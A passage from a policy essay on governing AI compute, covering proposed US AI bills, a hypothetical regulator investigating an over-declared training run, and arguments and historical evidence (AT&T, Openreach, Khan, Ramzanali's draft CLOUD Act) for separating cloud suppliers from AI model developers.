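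The proposals differ in how much the regulator would decide in advance. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

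Any of these would weaken a supplier's argument that it must judge its rivals because nobody else will. But the powers Transformer describes apply to developers and their models, so they would not necessarily stop a supplier from enforcing its own safety terms in the meantime. A regulator that approves models before release may also act too late to resolve a dispute during training. For compute, the most useful additions would be to require suppliers to send their records to the regulator and to let only the regulator stop a run for safety reasons.

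A regulator can also be biased or slow. The Commerce Department's Megaspeed inquiry reportedly stalled after Nvidia's lawyer contacted the investigators, which is a reason for caution about giving the department more decisions worth billions to the companies it oversees. The appeal panel and inspectors would be more credible if they did not report to the officials who made the original decision.

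### One suspicious training run

Suppose all this is in place, and a developer rents 100,000 H100s from a supplier that also sells its own models. The developer declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The regulator has fixed utilisation at 40%, so the supplier's software counts about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day, and the run should take about 15 days. A public rule requires a report if the total exceeds the declared amount by more than 25%.

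On day 19 the machines are still training and the count has reached 6.5 × 10²⁵, 30% too high. The software sends the chip count, running time and power records to the regulator, with a copy to the developer. The supplier's safety team can add a comment but cannot slow the machines, and the supplier's model team sees none of this information.

The developer replies the next day that a fault spoiled seven days of training, so it discarded the results and went back to an earlier version. Those seven days used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, leaving about 4.1 × 10²⁵ for the current model. A signed count could confirm this, but only part of the cluster supports one. The developer sends its training logs to the regulator, which does not pass them to the supplier.

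On day 21 the regulator still cannot rule out a second, undeclared model. It orders a pause of up to three days and gives its reasons, and the developer appeals. The panel finds that the logs and the supplier's power records both show an interruption when the developer said it had restarted the run. It lifts the order after two days. The public fund repays the $12 million cost of the idle chips because the supplier followed the rules and the regulator had a reasonable suspicion.

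Some months later, inspectors review the year's large jobs and find that one of the supplier's own training runs went 35% over its declared amount and that nobody reported it. The supplier says an engineer switched off the alerts for internal projects by mistake. The inspectors don't have to decide whether this is true. The rule required a report once a run went 25% over, and the supplier did not send one, so the inspectors can impose a penalty without proving that the supplier meant to favour its own model.

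The result would have been less certain if the developer had split the work between two suppliers. Each would have seen an ordinary job, and only a regulator that combined their records could have noticed the total. The rule would also have missed a small but dangerous model. The supplier could still decline to renew the developer's contract the following year and, if the regulator asked why, say that another customer had offered more, which would often be true.

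## Separating compute supply from model development

A supplier that declines to renew a rival developer's contract may have found a better-paying customer, or it may want to weaken a competitor. Conduct rules remove neither motive. Structural separation is meant to remove the second by forbidding one company to own both the supply business and a business that competes with its customers. Regulators have also tried milder forms, which change how the company operates but not who owns it.

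### From separate accounts to separate owners

Keeping separate accounts is the least demanding form of separation for a company. The company records what its supply business charges its other divisions, as if they were outside customers. A regulator could then see whether Google charged its Gemini team less for an hour of chip time than it charged Anthropic.

Accounts show little except prices, though. ERG (2007), an opinion from the European Regulators Group of national telecoms authorities, lists tactics that would not show up in accounts. Telephone companies had delayed new services, processed competitors' orders slowly and told their own retail staff about new products first. The group thought staff might do such things without instruction from senior managers, because staff rewards depended on the whole company's performance.

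Functional separation moves the supply business into a unit with its own staff, offices and information systems, and with managers whose pay depends on the unit's results. The unit must sell the same products to outsiders and to the company's other divisions, through the same ordering process, and announce new products to everyone at the same time. If Google Cloud were functionally separate, Gemini's researchers would wait in the same queue for chips as Anthropic's.

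Independent operation goes further by giving the unit its own board or making it a legally separate company under the same owner. *International Benchmark*, by Italy's former telephone monopoly TIM, distinguishes both arrangements from full structural separation, which allows no significant common ownership and bars each company from re-entering the other's market. Cave's *Six Degrees of Separation* describes further variants.

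| Form | What it would mean for Google | What could still bias its cloud business |
|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Google records a price for Gemini's chip time | Everything except hidden price differences |
| Functional separation | Gemini orders chips through the same system as Anthropic | Senior managers still gain when Gemini does well |
| Independent operation | A separate board decides who gets new chips | The same shareholders own both businesses |
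| Separate ownership | Google sells its cloud business or gives it to shareholders as a new company | Revenue from customers, and any owners the two companies share |

The United States tried independent operation in 1971, when telephone companies wanted to sell data processing. The FCC feared that these companies would favour their own services over those of independent firms that relied on their lines. Its "maximum separation" policy let a telephone company enter the business only through a subsidiary with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment, and barred the telephone company from using spare network capacity for data processing.

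The FCC's main difficulty was classifying services that combined transmission with processing, and by 1980 it had to replace its original distinction with a new one. It also limited the separation rule to AT&T and GTE, the two largest companies, and in 1986 it switched to equal-access rules. A law that separated compute from models would face the same classification problem, because cloud companies sell many services that combine the two.

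### Khan's case for separate ownership

In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the FTC, uses the FCC's experience, among other examples, to argue for bringing back structural separation. She was writing about Amazon's marketplace, Google's search engine, Facebook and Apple's App Store, each of which served businesses that its owner competed with.

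American lawmakers had often acted on such conflicts of interest without waiting for proof of abuse. A 1906 law, for example, restricted railways from carrying coal and other goods they had produced, because they had a reason to mistreat independent mines. Banking law kept banks out of other industries for a similar reason. A bank that owned a copper business could refuse loans to competing copper companies, much as a cloud company with its own models could refuse chips to competing developers.

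Khan also argues that separation is easier to administer than a ban on discrimination. Under a ban, a developer must notice the discrimination and then prove that the supplier treated a comparable customer better. It might never manage this with only a few training runs to compare. Under a separation rule, the regulator mainly has to establish who owns what. When it broke up AT&T, the US Justice Department made the related argument that a ban on discrimination would not be enough while the company still had an incentive to discriminate.

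Some of Khan's other reasons also apply to compute. Separation can stop a company from using protected profits in one market to finance aggressive expansion into another, and it can make vital services more resilient. For example, the FCC wanted telephone companies to keep spare capacity for emergencies, even though using it for data processing might have lowered costs. Khan adds that separation can promote diversity and limit concentrations of power.

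Khan doubted that functional separation would stop the misuse of customers' information. Firewalls need close monitoring, which American antitrust agencies had often neglected. Khan would therefore require the company to prove that it could safely run both businesses through separate affiliates.

Khan limits the argument to dominant companies that control a bottleneck with no real substitutes, and to activities that compete with the businesses that depend on it. She also says regulators should review each separation every two or three years. Except in banking, American authorities ended the separations she studied after deciding that the bottleneck had eased. The case for separation is weaker for compute than for a mine's only railway, because Anthropic rents from four integrated suppliers. But a developer that needs hundreds of thousands of chips within a few months may find that none of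 the other three has enough capacity.

### Applying the argument to AI

Law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman applied these ideas to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Sitaraman had presented the main points to a US Senate forum in *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman* (2023). He argued that cloud computing resembles electricity because many industries depend on it, it is very expensive to build, and large companies have lower costs. He also argued that separating the cloud from the models and applications that run on it would stop cloud companies from favoring their own products.

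He also proposed requiring cloud companies to serve everyone at public, uniform prices, and suggested that licences could require cloud and model providers to know their customers. Under this design, the companies doing the checks would no longer compete with the developers they checked.

A common objection to separation is that America needs large, integrated companies to compete with China. Sitaraman replied in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that competition is a critical driver of innovation over the long term. He was writing after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had matched leading American models with far fewer resources, which some people took as a reason not to regulate American companies. DeepSeek's success can support his argument, because it shows that a newcomer can catch up. But if a small company can compete with limited computing power, control of the cloud may matter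 less than he fears.

Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* also proposes that the dominant companies sell their cloud businesses. Asad Ramzanali offers the most detailed plan, and his neutrality proposals would accompany it. He works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, so his proposal and Sitaraman's are not independent.

### The draft bill

In September 2025 Ramzanali published sample text for a federal law, the Competitive and Secure CLOUD Act. It divides the industry using standard definitions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Infrastructure as a service means renting out processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. Platform as a service adds tools for building and running applications. The proposal groups the two together because they are hard to tell apart in practice and other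 businesses depend on them.

The other side includes AI models and applications, along with software as a service (finished programs that customers use over the internet). Starting twelve months after the law passed, a company that offered infrastructure or platform services could not own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a business that developed, sold or used anything on the other side. It could still use AI to improve its own operations, but could not offer that AI to customers. The rule would apply to cloud companies of every size.

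The draft also bars directors, officers, employees and contractors from working for both companies at once, so a separate AWS could not share engineers or board members with Amazon. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could all enforce the law, and anyone injured by a violation could sue for three times their losses.

The bill includes a KYC duty, but it would do little for AI safety. The bill would give the Commerce Department 90 days to finalise its January 2024 proposal on foreign customers, without the section on reporting the training of large AI models. Ramzanali notes that civil society groups had criticised that section as impractical and unrelated to any proven risk. The separated cloud companies would therefore know who their foreign customers were, but would not have to tell the government about anyone's training runs. The duty also would not extend to American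 developers.

### Who would have to separate

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell cloud services alongside their own models, so the draft clearly covers them. It is less clear whether it covers SpaceX. NIST defines cloud computing as on-demand access to a shared pool of resources that customers can obtain and release quickly. Leasing an entire data centre to one tenant, with 90 days' notice, hardly fits that definition. But SpaceX also rents out small clusters, which is much more like an ordinary cloud service and would probably bring the whole company under the rule.

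SpaceX could not comply with the draft just by spinning off its data centres to its shareholders. If the new company kept the same voting arrangements, Elon Musk could appoint most of the directors at both companies. The draft treats anyone who can appoint at least a quarter of a cloud company's directors as a cloud provider, so he would still have to give up either the data centres or Grok.

The line also covers companies that have little to do with the problem. Oracle has no frontier model, but it sells business software over the internet and would have to separate that from its cloud. Even Anthropic and OpenAI might have to choose, because they appear in Synergy's ranking of cloud suppliers and the draft has no minimum size. If a developer let customers build and run applications on its systems, a court might decide that it was offering a platform service.

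Nvidia could mostly avoid the rule, since the draft does not cover chip sales. It could sell chips to every cloud company, publish its own models and own shares in several developers. That would change if Nvidia rented out computing power or had enough influence over a cloud company in which it invests, such as CoreWeave. Ramzanali wrote in 2025 that Nvidia had entered the cloud market.

### Minority stakes and long contracts

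The draft presumes control at 25% of a company's shares, profits, assets or board seats. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was just above that level in October 2025 and may since have fallen below it. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are well below 25%, and Amazon's would stay below 25% even if Amazon converted all its notes.

The term "beneficial interest" is meant to cover smaller stakes, but the draft defines it as having access to competitively sensitive information about a company or being able to affect its strategic decisions, without mentioning share ownership. Under a literal reading, a cloud company could have a beneficial interest in any developer that rented its machines, because it would see that developer's plans for using chips. The law would then forbid an independent cloud company from serving any AI developer. A court would probably avoid this result by requiring some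 financial stake, but it would be better for the draft to state that requirement.

A numerical limit on shareholdings would be clearer. Even if Google had no models of its own, its stake in Anthropic would give it a reason to be lenient with Anthropic and harsh with Anthropic's competitors. A ban on any holding above, say, 1% would reduce both problems, though suppliers would have to sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares.

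Contracts could recreate some of the same interests after a separation. A separate AWS might promise most of its new chips to one developer for ten years in return for a share of the developer's revenue. Neither company would own the other, but AWS would profit from the developer's success and have fewer new chips to offer the developer's competitors. The draft's neutrality rules might prevent some of these deals, but its separation rule does not mention them. The Justice Department's settlement breaking up AT&T separated the ownership of the new local companies and also required them to give every long-distance carrier equal access.

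### Closing the cloud to keep the models

Ramzanali leaves out private clouds, which companies use only for themselves. This spares thousands of ordinary businesses with their own servers, but he acknowledges that it also leaves out companies such as Meta, which trains models in its own data centres.

The exemption also lets an integrated supplier comply by keeping its cloud business but no longer renting to outsiders, and using the machines for its own models. Google would probably rather sell its cloud business than close it to ordinary customers, because they are so valuable. But Google could keep the data centres with the best AI chips and put only the rest into the new company.

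A supplier that keeps its computing capacity for itself could sharply raise prices for other developers. Suppose a supplier provides 16% of rented AI capacity, which is Google's share of the whole cloud market, and then takes it all for its own use. If a 1% price increase reduces demand by about 1%, prices must rise by about 19% to bring demand down to the remaining supply. If customers respond only half as strongly, the increase must be about 42%. New data centres would eventually bring prices down, but until then the supplier's competitors would pay more, and the supplier would have broken no rule.

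A better draft would require a supplier leaving the rental business to honour its existing contracts and sell the capacity it had been renting out. This would be hard to enforce, because the supplier could start moving its newest chips to its own projects while Congress was still debating the bill. SpaceX might instead keep renting out computing power and part with Grok, given Musk's remarks about the money in the rental business.

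### What happened after AT&T

The break-up of AT&T is the best evidence on separate ownership. AT&T's local companies provided more than 85% of American local telephone service and bought most of their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company. On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up the local companies, which became seven independent regional firms. The break-up settlement barred these firms from making telephone equipment.

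After AT&T's breakup, its former local telephone companies soon bought more from other manufacturers. The share of their purchases that came from Western Electric, AT&T's equipment maker, fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, according to Olley and Pakes. This suggests that common ownership had been protecting Western Electric from competition, although some of its competitors may also have improved.

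*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patents in technologies where AT&T had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed about 19% more patents a year in AT&T's fields than the comparison would predict (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%). AT&T's successor companies filed about 24% fewer patents, but no fewer of the most important ones, and other companies more than made up the difference. Germany's public research foundation helped to fund the study, and one author acknowledged support from a start-up centre.

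Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but the industry's research spending also rose. The FCC had spent decades trying to encourage competition through conduct rules, so the result suggests that separation achieved something those rules had not. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase of about 15% in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911.

ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) warns that breaking up today's technology companies could be enormously costly and would be justified only if cheaper measures could not achieve the same benefits. AT&T was also much more dominant than any cloud company. Long-distance calls became cheaper after 1984, but the FCC was also reducing the fees that long-distance carriers paid to local companies, so the break-up does not explain the whole drop in prices.

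### Openreach and the electricity networks

Britain chose a milder remedy for BT, its former telephone monopoly. In 2005 BT promised the regulator, Ofcom, that it would put the lines into homes and businesses under a functionally separate unit, Openreach, and so avoided an inquiry that could have led to full separation. ERG noted that BT's share price rose after the announcement and did relatively well over the next two years, so investors evidently did not expect the change to ruin the company.

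The number of BT lines that competitors had taken over to provide their own broadband rose from fewer than 200,000 in 2005 to more than five million by the end of 2008. Ofcom was then able to stop regulating wholesale broadband across most of the country. But BT had also cut what it charged for these lines, so we cannot tell how much of the growth came from the separation. *Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) found that such competition made broadband faster but, after the early years, did not increase the number of people who had it.

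Openreach did not end complaints. In 2016 Ofcom concluded that BT could still favour its own retail business when deciding where to invest. In March 2017 BT agreed to make Openreach a separate legal company with its own board, although BT still owns it. Later that month Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had improperly reduced the compensation it owed other telephone companies for late installations. Openreach has since built fibre connections to about 20 million homes and businesses, so separation within the group did not prevent heavy investment.

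Evidence from electricity is more mixed. In 1998, New Zealand forced companies to separate the ownership of local power lines from generation and retail sales. *Ownership Unbundling in Electricity Distribution* (Nillesen and Pollitt, 2011) found that this lowered the networks' costs and improved their service but did not bring the competition the government wanted. *Vertical Disintegration in the European Electricity Sector* (Gugler, Liebensteiner and Schmitt, 2017) estimated that a typical large European utility saved about 14% of its costs by owning both generation and transmission, and separation would lose those savings.

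These cases suggest that separate ownership changes how a supplier treats its competitors, while a separate unit inside the same company helps less and still needs supervision. ETNO, which lobbied for Europe's established telephone companies, made the need for permanent supervision one of its main objections to compulsory functional separation. None of these cases shows whether separation makes a company better at safety checks.

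### The costs of splitting a cloud company

Google's chip designers can learn directly from the people who train Gemini, and the Gemini team can prepare for a new chip long before anyone else sees it. Separate companies would have to arrange this by contract. Anthropic already trains on chips designed by Google and Amazon, so contracts can work, but they may not cover every problem that engineers in one company would solve together.

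An integrated company can also use idle chips for its own research. Suppose a cloud company has 40,000 chips that customers do not need for 12 hours each night. At $2.50 per chip per hour, that idle time is worth $1.2 million a night, or $438 million a year. A separate cloud company could rent the chips to any developer, though probably at a discount, so separation would lose only part of that value.

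Separation might make data centres more expensive to finance. Google can pay for them partly with its advertising profits, while an independent company may have to borrow at a higher rate. Borrowing $50 billion at 9%, the rate on Broadcom's chip notes for Anthropic, would cost $2 billion a year more than borrowing it at 5%. At Amazon, by contrast, the cloud business was supporting the rest of the company. Ramzanali calculated that AWS earned about 60% of Amazon's operating profit in the year to March 2025. He also argues that shareholders might gain from a split, because some customers avoid buying from a competitor and some investors would pay more for a company that only sells cloud services.

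Separation can bring back the double markup described earlier, though the effect should be small when several suppliers compete or when developers commit to large fixed payments. Khan accepts this drawback and the risk that a platform would invest less if it could not compete with its customers, but expects other companies' innovation to make up for it.

Some critics worry that start-ups would attract less investment if large platforms could not buy them. Khan answers that such a ban would affect only a few possible buyers, and points out that one of these critics was counsel at a law firm with Google as a client. Anthropic's stock-market listing shows that investors in a developer can sell their shares without a takeover.

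The transition could be the biggest drawback of separation. AT&T and the Justice Department settled in January 1982, so the company had almost two years to prepare for the break-up. Ramzanali's draft allows one year, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google would all have to divide their staff, software, data centres and contracts. Model developers would be moving their most valuable secrets between systems during that year, and mistakes and thefts are most likely during such moves. A longer deadline would reduce this risk but give suppliers more time to keep the best chips for themselves.

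### Whether competition makes separation unnecessary

A hostile supplier cannot do developers much harm if they can easily find another. Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* argues that finding one is getting easier. It cites evidence of more than 100 companies that provide computing power for generative AI, including specialists whose revenue was more than doubling each year. Many customers used several suppliers, and the inflation-adjusted price of processing power had fallen. The study relied on research from April to June 2025 and does not name a client who paid for it. Meyers and Bourreau, whose project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, were similarly optimistic.

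But a company that can rent out 500 chips cannot replace one that can rent out 100,000. Copenhagen Economics acknowledges that conditions may differ between training a model from scratch and lighter work such as adapting or running one, and that this needs more research. Safety checks and access to large clusters both matter most when training from scratch.

Market shares have changed slowly. Figures accompanying Ramzanali's draft bill gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google a combined 66% of the market. Three months later, *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025) put their shares at 29%, 20% and 13%, a total of 62%. By the third quarter of 2026 the total was 61%. Amazon has lost market share, but mostly to Google, which is also an integrated supplier.

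Competition among compute suppliers would therefore have to grow much stronger before the largest developers could ignore a hostile one. The existing competition is still a reason to try functional separation first, because it is cheaper and easier to adjust than separate ownership. Separate ownership would be easier to justify if a functionally separate supplier still discriminated against rival developers, or if developers lost the alternatives they have now.

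### CoreWeave as an independent checker

CoreWeave, which has no frontier model, already resembles the kind of company that separation would create. It has no competing chatbot that would benefit from a delay to Anthropic's training run, so it would have little reason to invent a safety problem unless another customer offered to pay more for the compute.

CoreWeave's ownership limits its independence. Ramzanali lists Nvidia and OpenAI among its investors and Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, among its customers. OpenAI received $350 million of CoreWeave shares in 2025 as part of its $11.9 billion contract, so CoreWeave would not be fully independent when checking OpenAI, even if the stake is small. Nvidia also supplies CoreWeave's chips and owns shares in several developers, which CoreWeave might hesitate to report.

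CoreWeave has also depended heavily on a few customers. Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024, according to its prospectus. Suppose a supplier makes a profit of $1 billion a year, 60% of it from one developer, and finds a violation that would stop that developer for six months if reported. If the supplier can replace half the lost profit, reporting costs it $150 million. If there is a 20% chance that someone discovers its silence, the fine and the damage to its reputation must together exceed $750 million to make reporting worthwhile. A supplier with large debts might be unable to pay $750 million, which is three-quarters of its annual profit in this example, while Amazon or Google could pay it easily.

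CoreWeave has some protection against losing a customer. In 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion that runs until 2032. CoreWeave therefore loses less money if it turns a customer away, but it is also more dependent on Nvidia. Separation would not solve the general problem of leniency, just as brokers' self-regulator still depended on their fees after FINRA was created.

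CoreWeave may not know whose work it is running. In 2025 Google arranged to use CoreWeave's capacity to serve OpenAI. CoreWeave would bill Google and would need information from Google to find out what OpenAI was doing. A law that separated every cloud company from its models could still leave gaps like this, unless suppliers also had to identify the companies to which their customers sublet machines.

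Counting chips and checking identities require no special knowledge of AI models, so an independent supplier could do both about as well as Google. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is much harder. CoreWeave has some relevant experience because in 2025 it bought Weights & Biases, whose software helps developers record and compare training runs. But knowing how a run is progressing is different from knowing what the finished model can do, and Ramzanali's ban on software services might force CoreWeave to sell that business. It would then have to hire outside evaluators for any model it was supposed to test. If it could choose and pay them itself, it could pick the ones least likely to drive away a customer.
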